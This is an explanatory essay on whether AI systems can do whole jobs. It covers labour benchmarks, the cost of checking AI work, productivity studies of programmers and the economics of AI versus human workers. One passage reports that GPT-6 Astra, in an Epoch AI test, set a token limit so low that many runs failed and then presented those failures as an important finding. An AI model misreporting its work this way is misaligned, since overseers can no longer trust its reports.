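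The Center's explanation is that judging the work takes the same skills as doing it. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the shapes, and AI agents are still poor at using such software. GDPval has a milder version of the problem, since its automated grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another. We should be suspicious of rapid progress on any benchmark where an AI grades complicated work, because as models learn to make things that look finished, the AI judge may pass work that a client would reject.

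#### Longer projects were not harder

Many forecasts of AI progress use a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can reliably complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. This measure assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The assumption works reasonably well for programming, but in the Remote Labor Index the success rate did not fall as projects got longer and, if anything, rose slightly. Current models need only minutes for some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or try out a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly.

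A model that can do a full day's programming may therefore be unable to do an hour's work in another trade, so we can't use the length of workers' tasks to estimate which workers are at risk.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI employs researchers, so it has a practical reason to know whether AI can do their work. In an early trial, its researcher Anson Ho tested AI on tasks from his own job. The AI failed all of them, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Epoch has since expanded the idea into a series called the Epoch Automation Reports. According to Mantell and Stewart, it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It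 had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with average scores of 65 percent, meaning that their work met 65 percent of the requirements Epoch AI would use to assess an employee's work. Hong and colleagues still consider this a failure, because they would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65 percent of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

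One of Astra's mistakes shows why such work needs checking. In a pilot experiment testing other AI models, it set their token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The report would have looked complete to anyone who didn't examine the set-up. Fable 5.1's design failure was easier to spot. Although it had many examples of Epoch AI's style, it produced a graph cluttered with too much information, while a human designer made a simple one.

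The models did better on coding and data analysis, where the goal was clear, and worse where they had to use judgement or learn a style from examples. One would expect roughly this pattern if companies train models largely on tasks with checkable answers, though Epoch AI's test can't establish the cause.

Epoch AI now partly automates basic chart-making in its daily work, because Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. Epoch AI also removed the task from the test, which was sensible but means that the 65 percent leaves out a task the models can do. If testers keep removing tasks that AI has mastered, the average can stay low while people hand over more of the work.

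New models followed within weeks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch AI's tasks, and none met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, but they still could not do the organisation's work unsupervised.

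A dozen or so tasks at one small research group can't represent the economy, and Epoch AI wrote the tasks, set the standard and judged the results. Unlike most benchmark designers, though, the people who set the standard know what they need from a colleague.

### Right on average, wrong unpredictably

An employer also needs to know whether a model that did a task correctly on Monday will do it correctly on Tuesday. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built by Google researchers, tests this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. The questions in the Google benchmark come in families of four close variants, and the researchers ran them repeatedly on 18 models.

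The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When one success in four tries was enough, they solved at least one question in every family of variants. But when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants of the same question, they averaged 85.8 percent, and the best scored 92.4 percent. Among all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it could do every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

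So the models mostly had the necessary ability but failed to use it reliably. Unreliability can be worse for an employer than a clear inability. If a model gets three invoices in a hundred wrong, and nobody knows which three, someone may have to check them all. Errors also build up when each step depends on the last. If errors were independent, a model that gets each step right 97 percent of the time would complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 54 percent of the time.

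We shouldn't take 85.8 percent as the models' reliability in ordinary office work, though, because the researchers were looking for weak spots. They kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they also wanted failures that would seem absurd to the public. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. A lawyer who gives a model plain text might therefore see far fewer mistakes than these results suggest, while an architect might see more. Poor visual perception may also help explain why models do so badly on the Remote Labor Index, where much of the work is visual.

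Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work and had early access to Fable 5.2, came away with a different impression. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls the model "almost" AGI and says that its uneven performance is no longer a matter of simple errors or hallucinations, which makes the remaining gaps harder to describe. Kelly and colleagues show that simple errors have not disappeared, but someone who uses a model mainly for writing and coding might seldom see them. Mollick agrees that Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

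### How much of the economy the tests cover

Even a perfect score on these tests would leave much of the economy untested. GDPval has tasks from 44 of the more than 800 occupations in the US government's standard classification. That is about 5 percent of occupations, though probably a larger share of wages, because OpenAI chose sectors that contribute most to GDP. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It leaves out physical labour, jobs like tutoring and customer service that involve dealing directly with clients, and work whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results.

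In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that a benchmark should concentrate on the fields where the best models matter most, rather than aim for broad coverage. They think it was a mistake to choose GDPval's fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are very uneven and the best models are already not worth their price for many tasks. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

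GDPx is a good way to follow the best models but a poor way to predict broad displacement, which has to reach many occupations. If a model got full marks on GDPx, chip designers might have reason to worry about their jobs, but we would learn very little about the risk to receptionists. GDPval is more useful for predicting broad displacement because it covers a wider range of work, even if some of its tasks are worth too little to justify using an expensive model.

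Benchmarks also vary in quality. In October, Epoch AI published verdicts on four of them, marking one as verified and three as flawed. Four more did not provide enough information for a verdict. Epoch AI also labels the Remote Labor Index "Not enough info", which is a reason not to rely too heavily on one number from the index, though it is not a finding of error.

### What the gap means for the argument about AGI

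The earlier illustration gave each step of the chain an 80 percent chance of following from the one before. That now looks too high for the step from scores to acceptable work, at least for visual projects and open-ended research. July's best models failed more than 80 percent of the freelance projects, and November's still could not meet Epoch AI's standard. Much of the AI's work isn't good enough yet, which is enough to explain why freelance designers and researchers have not lost their work to AI on a large scale, without assuming that firms are slow or managers timid.

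This also counts directly against the claim that current systems are AGI under the economic definition. A rejected bathroom design is much more direct evidence than unemployment figures, because many things can keep a capable system from displacing workers. If a system has every file it needs, a day to work and a clear brief, and still can't satisfy the client, slow adoption by companies can't explain the failure.

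The cognitive definition is harder to judge by this standard, because the Remote Labor Index compares the AI with a different specialist in each project. A jeweller who designs engagement rings would probably fail at animation, architecture and most other work in the index. Few individuals could pass 15.8 percent of such varied projects. So Fable 5 may already have a wider range of professional skills than almost any single person, even though it is usually worse than the specialist a client would hire.

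None of this suggests that the gap will last. The automation rate rose more than sixfold in nine months, and the July results predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the best rate today is probably higher. The ratio of passes to failures rose about sevenfold over those nine months. As a rough projection, another sevenfold rise would bring the automation rate to about 58 percent by April 2027. Some of the earlier gain came from better tools and bigger budgets, which may not help as much a second time. If the ratio grew only half as much on a logarithmic scale, the automation rate would be about 34 percent.

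A single nine-month period is little to extrapolate from, and the remaining projects may be the hardest. But even on the slower path, AI would go from completing one in forty of these projects to a client's satisfaction at the index's launch to completing a third of them within about eighteen months. A sceptic who relies on the gap between tests and work has good evidence for late 2026, but should expect to recheck it every few months.

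## From separate tasks to whole jobs

An AI could do acceptable work on most of the tasks in a job and still not replace the person who holds it. Suppose a bookkeeper works 40 hours a week, and AI can now do 32 hours of that work instantly. She spends the other eight chasing clients for missing receipts and deciding how to treat unusual expenses, which takes as long per client as before. If she fills her whole week with that remaining work, she can serve at most five times as many clients, because the tasks AI can't do still take up her time.

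After a fivefold gain in productivity, a firm with a fixed number of clients might keep only one bookkeeper out of five, so partial automation can eliminate jobs. But the firm still needs that last bookkeeper, and how many of the others it keeps depends on how much more bookkeeping its clients buy once the price falls.

### Errors and the time it takes to find them

The fivefold figure holds only if nobody has to check the AI's share of the work. An AI would have to be very reliable to do a long job unchecked. If a job has 20 steps and an AI gets each one right 98 percent of the time, it gets all 20 right about 67 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, that falls to about 36 percent. To complete 95 percent of such jobs without a mistake, it would need to get each step right about 99.7 percent of the time.

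People also make mistakes, but they get through long jobs because they notice and fix many of them. An AI that fixed half of its own mistakes would get 99 percent of steps right instead of 98, which would raise its chance of getting all 20 right from 67 to 82 percent. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster in a few jobs, perhaps because the AI misunderstood the instructions, more of the other jobs will be free of errors.

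Until an AI is that reliable, somebody has to review its work. Suppose the review takes a quarter of the time that the automated part used to take. Work that used to fill 40 hours of the bookkeeper's time then takes 16, eight for checking and eight for her own tasks. Her output rises 2.5-fold instead of fivefold.

| Share of hours automated | No checking | Checking takes a quarter of the old time | Checking takes half of the old time |
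|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 5 times | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 3.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 95 percent | 20 times | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 100 percent | no limit | 4 times | 2 times |

If no one has to check the AI's work, raising the automated share from 80 to 95 percent quadruples the gain. If checking a task takes a quarter of the time the task used to take, the same increase raises the gain only from 2.5 to 3.5 times, and even full automation can't raise it above 4 times. A better model would help much more by needing less review than by taking on extra tasks.

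### One weak step can spoil the product

So far, the tasks have affected each other only by competing for the bookkeeper's time. In many jobs, a mistake in one task also ruins the others. The essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* traces this idea to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. He called it the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, production takes many steps and the qualities of those steps multiply, so one bad step can make the rest worthless.

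Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the model to AI. A job has n tasks, and a worker divides a fixed number of hours equally among them, doing each at quality q. If a machine takes over k of the tasks and does them at quality θ, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. If quality rises in proportion to time, total output changes by a factor of:

(θ/q)ᵏ × (n/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

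If the machine takes over five of ten tasks, the factor is (θ/q)⁵ × 2⁵. Output therefore rises if the machine is more than half as good as the worker was. The tasks the machine can't do make the worker more valuable, so pay can rise under partial automation. For the same reason, Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual exposure indices, which add up each task's risk separately, overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another.

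The numbers in this version of the model are not realistic, though. The model assumes that doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality, so output would rise 32-fold if the machine were exactly as good as the worker. But a client meeting doesn't become twice as good by lasting twice as long. If extra time helps less than the model assumes, the machine has to be better than the model implies before the firm gains from using it.

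The protection also depends on how many tasks the job has. The essay on exposure compares a management consultant, who does research, analysis, presentations and client meetings, with a long-haul truck driver, who mostly drives. Suppose automating one task costs a firm $10 million. The firm saves only part of a worker's time if 19 other tasks still need a person, but it saves the whole salary if that task is the last one. The truck driver may therefore be at greater risk than the consultant, despite having a lower exposure score.

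A reader commenting on the essay concludes from this that firms might have little reason to automate the last few tasks in a complicated job until AI could do all of them, and that the job might then disappear almost overnight. Until then, workers would become more and more valuable. If so, steady employment and even rising pay in an occupation would not show that it was safe. The bookkeeper, for example, becomes 5, 10 and 20 times as productive when AI can do the work that fills 80, 90 and 95 percent of her hours, but at 100 percent the firm doesn't need her.

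### Can firms save on checking?

People can do less checking if they let AI do several steps in a row and look only at the result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps, the data scientist can check just the report instead of checking the data, analysis and report separately.

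Suppose a report takes three steps, each check takes 30 minutes, and the AI redoes whatever fails a check. If the AI gets each step right 95 percent of the time, checking only the finished report takes about 35 minutes on average, while checking each step takes about 95 minutes. If it gets each step right only half the time, seven out of eight reports fail, and checking only the finished report takes four hours on average, compared with three hours for checking each step.

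A firm might therefore get little from better models for a while, then reorganise the work all at once when long chains of AI steps become worthwhile. It might even let AI do a step that a person does better, because handing the work to a person mid-chain would add another check. The position of the tasks matters as well as their number, because AI can do four neighbouring steps as one block with one check, while four steps scattered through a job need four.

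Demirer, Horton and colleagues found signs of this in data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude. The steps people gave to AI tended to be adjacent, and people used AI less where the exposed steps were scattered, even when the share of exposed steps was the same. The researchers had to use a language model to order the tasks in each occupation, but they found the same clustering in business processes that practitioners had ordered themselves.

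The saving depends on errors being visible in the final result. Someone who read only GPT-6 Astra's report on its pilot experiment for Epoch AI would have missed the faulty token limit. Checking the final result properly can mean reconstructing the whole chain, and then the 30 minutes in the earlier example would grow with every step.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect checking AI's work to become the main limit on what AI adds to the economy. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which remain scarce. They note that the first popular uses of AI, such as chat, images and short code, produced results a person can judge in seconds. As agents take on longer and more consequential work, the gap between what they can produce and what people can afford to check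 should widen.

They also worry that there will be fewer competent checkers. Junior employees learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, and if AI does that work, fewer of them will become experts. Using AI to check AI may give false confidence, because the checker can have the same blind spots as the system it checks. For example, the AI judge on the Remote Labor Index passed two to three times as many projects as human evaluators did.

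But Catalini and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and verification doesn't always depend so heavily on people. Programmers use automated tests that catch many faults in seconds. Employers also don't check everything a trusted colleague does. If the bookkeeper reviewed a random tenth of the AI's work, her checking would fall from 8 hours to 0.8, and her output would be about 4.5 times what it was before AI, but nine-tenths of the AI's errors would get through. A firm might accept that for internal memos, where errors do less harm, but not for tax returns.

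### What happened when programmers got faster

Software is the best place to look for these effects, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record almost everything they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting.

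The developers reached the target after ten months. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The effect of AI itself is less certain than the doubling. The main estimate, which compared developers with colleagues in the same month, was a 1.46-fold increase, but some stricter methods gave much smaller figures. The gain was concentrated in newer code. In software from before 2022, it was about 12 percent, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

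Reviewing did become a bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Humans reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, while AI reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment, so the share of changes with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

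So the company coped with the shortage of human attention partly by using less of it. Catalini and colleagues fear this, but the damage they predict did not appear. Developers reversed accepted changes no more often than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. According to He and colleagues, this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't prove that the code is sound. Some security holes and badly structured code take years to cause trouble, and a team that has stopped reading its code may notice fewer faults.

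The same thing may be happening elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 2,135 open-source repositories from organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did. That gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so it may reflect which contributors use AI more than how reviewers treat AI-assisted changes. Among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", however, the review rate fell from about 50 percent before coding agents were in use to below 30 percent.

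Accepted code still needs more work before it becomes a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, and measured output at each stage from writing code to publishing software. The table gives the estimated level of output for developers who use all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

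| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain this with a "weak-link" model, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one of these can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The estimates fit a value of 0.25, so a large increase in code adds little without more people to review it and turn it into a product.

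The model also limits how much extra code can raise output. Suppose that a 1 percent increase in code initially raises output at the next stage by 0.8 percent. With an elasticity of 0.25 and no extra human effort at that stage, doubling the code raises output by about 49 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 71 percent. The bookkeeper's limit was much higher, a fivefold gain, because she could move her spare hours to the bottleneck. The model holds human effort at the later stages fixed, but a firm that retrained its programmers as reviewers and product managers could do better, so the early figures may understate what AI will eventually add.

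Releases are also an imperfect measure of finished work. A release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one, so developers might be shipping more than 30 percent more software. The researchers therefore looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in some stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Either many of the additional apps were poor or people had no time to discover them. Neither the GitHub figures nor the marketplace data cover software that companies write for their own use, where the results may be different.

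### How much of each occupation AI covers

For the rest of the economy, the evidence is about tasks that people bring to AI. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, compared the use of Claude with O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations and their tasks. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that McCrory found no occupation in which Claude handles all the tasks. McCrory calls Claude's abilities "stubbornly jagged" and thinks complex work still needs people to direct it and catch the errors. In his view, this partly explains why unemployment has not risen among the most exposed workers.

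The absence of a fully covered occupation rules out nearly complete coverage of tasks, but not extensive coverage. Suppose there were 800 occupations with 20 tasks each, and Claude had an independent 70 percent chance of handling each task. We would expect it to cover every task in fewer than one occupation. At 80 percent, we would expect it to do so in about nine.

Other figures suggest that coverage is far from complete. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that 49 percent of jobs could use AI in at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36 percent a year earlier. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude covered 33 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, although language models could in theory help with 94 percent. The coverage figures are records of use, and people may not give Claude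 a task because they haven't thought of it or because they prefer another company's model. They may also ask Claude for help and then discard the answer.

A list of tasks also leaves out the work of coordinating them. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* gives the example of a lawyer who is about to settle a dispute between siblings when the client decides to go to court. The lawyer has to change the plan while keeping sight of what the client wants. In tests from early 2026, the best models completed 64 to 78 percent of professional tasks in law, medicine, consulting and finance when the steps were fixed. When agents had to move between applications and files by themselves, they succeeded about 25 percent of the time, and they failed most often because they lost track of the task. Newer models would probably do better, but the gap shows that a model can complete the separate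 tasks in a job and still fail when it has to combine them.

### Skills that people learn on the spot

Dwarkesh Patel thinks the main ability models lack is learning on the job. In his December 2025 essay, he recalls a dinner with a biologist who had been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or just looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy.

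Patel thinks this reply misses why people are worth employing. One could train a model to recognise macrophages on slides prepared by this laboratory, but the next laboratory prepares them differently, and the biologist will have another small task tomorrow. Building a training program for each would cost more than it saved. A new colleague needs only a few examples and an occasional correction. In his view, most jobs require so many of these small, local skills that no company can automate even one job by training a model on a fixed set of them.

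His earlier essay, published on Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2025, compares working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. He found that models learned his preferences during a long session but lost them when it ended. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor would understand his channel as well after six months as a human would. He says GPT-6 still can't do that job.

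*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to the June essay, argues that much of this is a problem of technique. If a few paragraphs of Patel's writing were enough for a model to learn his style, he could give it a collection of such examples at the start of every session. A very long context (the text a model can take into account at once), stored memories, purpose-built tools and occasional retraining could do much of the rest. The saxophone comparison also leaves out some of the machine's advantages, such as the ability to restart a model from the same state as often as one likes. Human learning takes years too, since doctors train for most of a decade and many employees earn their firm nothing for years.

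In the discussion under Patel's essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected instead that models failed at most useful tasks because they got confused or worked badly as agents, well before a lack of on-the-job learning could matter. He thinks human and machine learning differ in degree. In his view, models are worse than people at judging whether they have done something well and learn less from each correction, but they are improving at both.

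The evidence since then is mixed. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 almost perfectly when it kept its hidden reasoning from turn to turn, so it can learn within a session. It did much worse when it could carry forward only its own notes, which is roughly what we would expect from the saxophone comparison. Examples aren't always enough either. Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of Epoch AI's graphs to imitate and still drew a cluttered one. But memory tools are easier to improve than the underlying model, and a company that runs thousands of copies has to teach each lesson only once.

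In the workplaces where AI has been most useful, people seem to have done much of the learning. He et al. found that developers' output was about 1.5 times its earlier level after three months of using AI, and almost 2 times after nine. Better models arrived during the same period, so the gain can't all be due to practice. But McCrory also finds that users who know more about their field succeed more often with Claude and recover better from its mistakes. If the model could learn the job by itself, the user's expertise should matter less.

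### Does a missing skill count against AGI?

If a system has to do whole jobs to qualify as AGI, a single missing skill can disqualify it. Under Patel's standard, which counts only completely automated jobs, an AI that does 19 of a consultant's 20 tasks superbly gets no credit for that job. OpenAI's Charter is less clear because it refers to "most economically valuable work". A system that could do the work in 80 percent of the hours of every job could do most of the economy's work without being able to take over a single job.

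*We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) sets a higher bar than either, defining AGI as the ability to do all valuable work with computing power alone. In its model, an economy with AGI and ever more computing power eventually automates every task that growth depends on, and people may be left with work such as crafts or live performance. If growth still depended on human work after decades of abundant computing, that would be strong evidence against AGI in this sense. It would be much weaker evidence in the short run, because in the model people may keep doing work that an AGI could do while computing is scarce and better used elsewhere.

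The reason a task stays with a person therefore matters. If an AI tried to interpret the biologist's slides and failed, it lacks an ability. If it could interpret them but the law requires a doctor's signature, a doctor would still be needed even if the AI were perfect. Usage figures such as McCrory's don't distinguish these cases, so they are weaker evidence against AGI than a failed attempt is.

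Under most cognitive definitions, a missing skill is a sign of uneven ability. A brilliant chemist who can't manage a budget is still intelligent, and the same might be true of a model that can prove theorems but loses track of what a client wants. An inability to learn is harder to excuse, because people fill their other gaps by learning. ARC Prize defines AGI entirely by the ability to learn. By that standard, a model that could solve every olympiad problem but needed retraining for each new laboratory would not be AGI, even if every laboratory could afford the retraining.

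## The cost of AI relative to a human worker

Even if AI can do a whole job, employers still have to decide whether it is worth the money. They have little reason to replace a bookkeeper who costs $40 an hour with AI that does her job equally well for $400 an hour. Besides the model's advertised price, they pay for checking its work and for failed attempts.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a firm gives a piece of work to an AI first, and hires a person only if the AI fails. Let *a* be the cost of the AI's attempt, *r* the cost of checking the result, *p* the probability that the result is acceptable, and *h* the price a person would charge. The firm always pays *a* + *r*. With probability 1 − *p* it also has to pay *h*, so its average cost is:

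a + r + (1 − p) × h

Without the AI, the firm would pay *h*. Trying the AI first is therefore cheaper when:

a + r < p × h

The right-hand side is the average amount that the firm avoids paying for human work. If an AI succeeds half the time at a task that a human would be paid $100 to do, the firm should spend no more than $50 on the attempt and the check together.

The rule is the same if the firm keeps retrying the AI instead of turning to a person. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the firm needs 1/*p* attempts on average and pays (*a* + *r*)/*p* for each acceptable result. That is less than *h* under the same condition. In practice, a model that fails to draw the prongs on a ring will probably fail again, so retrying often costs more than the formula implies.

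### A $200 freelance project

The Remote Labor Index provides figures for most of these quantities. Scale AI puts the median price of its projects at $200. The Center for AI Safety let Claude Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, and the model passed 15.8 percent of them. For a typical project, *p* × *h* is therefore about $32. A client who tried Fable 5 first would avoid paying for $32 of freelance work on average, but could spend up to $150 on the model, plus the cost of having someone review the result.

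This comparison is too harsh on the AI, because the Center set the cap high enough that most attempts should cost less. The average project is also worth $632.60, much more than the median one, and using that figure would raise the expected saving to about $100 if Fable 5 did equally well on expensive projects, though it may not. Scale AI reports that when the index launched, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 percent of the projects but earned only $1,720, or 1.2 percent, of the $143,991 that the freelancers had earned, so its successes were mostly on cheaper work. With a budget of up to $30 for each of 240 projects, Manus could have spent $7,200 to save $1,720.

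Clients can also choose which projects to give the AI, and successes at launch clustered in a few kinds of work, such as sound effects and logos. If a client knew that Fable 5 passed 60 percent of $200 sound-effects projects, it would be worth paying up to $120 in total for each attempt and the check of its output. AI could take over particular kinds of work completely even if its average success rate is low. A company that can't tell in advance which projects will succeed doesn't get the benefit of choosing.

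A model that is too expensive to replace a freelancer can also be cheap enough to replace a consultant. The median project took 11.5 hours, so these freelancers earned roughly $17 an hour. If a client would otherwise have paid a consultant $100 an hour for the same 11.5 hours, *h* would be $1,150 and the expected saving would be $182, which is more than the full $150 cap.

Fable 5 is no longer the best model. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) reports Anthropic's figures for newer models, which are 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 has already passed the 34 percent that the slower of the earlier projections gave for April 2027. The table shows how different success rates and costs would affect a $200 project if checking the work cost $20, a little over an hour's pay at the freelancers' rate.

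| Success rate | Attempt costs $150 | Attempt costs $50 | Attempt costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.8 percent | lose $138 | lose $38 | save $2 |
| 41.3 percent | lose $87 | save $13 | save $53 |
| 80 percent | lose $10 | save $90 | save $130 |

At $50 an attempt, the client would lose money with Fable 5's success rate but save a little with Fable 5.2's. Lower prices also help, but even if Fable 5 were free, the client would save less than $12 per project, because a freelancer would still have to do the work five times out of six.

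#### Failed work still costs something, and may be worth something

The cost-savings measure in Scale AI's index counts a failed project as a saving of zero. This overstates the savings, because the client still pays for the failed attempt. Suppose an AI tries ten $200 projects at $50 each and succeeds at two. By this measure, it saves 75 percent on each of those two and nothing on the others, for an average of 15 percent. But the client has spent $500 on the AI and $1,600 on freelancers for the other eight projects. The total of $2,100 is 5 percent more than the $2,000 that freelancers alone would have cost.

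The break-even rule makes the opposite mistake when a person can repair the AI's work instead of starting again. If repairing a failure costs a fraction *f* of the full price, the condition becomes:

a + r < h × (1 − f × (1 − p))

If repairs take half as much work as starting from nothing, Fable 5's expected saving on a $200 project rises from $32 to about $116. Even work that is *never* acceptable as delivered can be worth buying. Hong and colleagues say that output from the models that met 65 percent of Epoch AI's requirements can help, but a human still has to evaluate it and fix each mistake. For some failures *f* is close to 1 or above it, meaning that repairs take about as much work as starting over, or more. GPT-5.5's picture of a bathroom was attractive, for example, but someone would have to build the 3D model behind it again.

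The formula also assumes that the check catches every failure. If it missed one failure per hundred projects, and that failure cost $5,000 to fix, that would add $50 to the average cost of a project, as much as the whole spending limit for most of the models.

### Tokens, attempts and accepted results

AI companies charge by the token, but employers want finished work, whose price can change quite differently from the price of a token.

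Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, found that GPT-6 Astra cost less than $6 an hour in its tests. Astra produced about 33 tokens a second, or 118,800 an hour, which comes to $5.94 at OpenAI's price of $50 per million output tokens. This excludes the text the model reads, which costs $10 per million tokens, with separate rates for cached text. An agent that read 3 million uncached tokens in an hour, perhaps by going through a large collection of files, would cost another $30.

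The $6 is also the price of a single agent. Latent Space often ran 20 to 50 at once under the direction of a main one, which at the same rate would cost roughly $120 to $300 an hour. It says a junior AI engineer costs $200 to $1,000 a day, and that GPT-6 can do such a person's work for $100 over two days. If so, an attempt costs between a twentieth and a quarter of what the engineer would cost for those two days. If having someone review the result adds $100, the AI would need to succeed half the time to match the cost of the cheapest engineer, but only a tenth of the time to match the most expensive. Latent Space was enthusiastic after using more than 20 billion tokens during early access, for which OpenAI had given it generous limits. But it did not publish a success rate, so we can't tell how much the AI would save, if anything.

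An hourly rate is also misleading if the AI and the person work at different speeds. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, the test of computer use. At $6 an hour, that is $4 per attempt. Its score there includes partial credit, so it can't serve as *p*. Suppose instead that half the results are fully correct, and that an employee who earns $36 an hour spends five minutes checking each one, which costs $3. If the employee could do the task in 20 minutes, their work would cost $12. The AI would then cost $7 per attempt and save only $6 of work on average, so the employee would be cheaper despite an hourly rate six times as high.

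The price of an attempt can rise while the price of tokens falls. According to the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20 percent more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of reading cached text by 75 percent. The newer model also scored higher, so the extra cost could still be worthwhile. When an attempt costs 20 percent more, each accepted result still costs less if the success rate rises by more than 20 percent.

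### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of a *fixed* level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. Their estimate is based on the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

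The cost of reaching a given score falls at different rates, depending on the subject and how long ago models first reached that score. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when models first reach a score, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up. Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found a yearly fall of only about 3-fold on a mathematics competition, and another that found falls of 10- to 1,000-fold depending on the level of performance.

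In the discussion under Roodman and Bye's article, the economist Nils Lehr asks how much of the price decline is due to AI companies selling at a loss with investors' money. If they are, part of the fall could reverse when investors want a return. It would be hard to explain a 725-fold fall mainly by subsidies, though, unless the original price was close to cost and the new price is a tiny fraction of cost.

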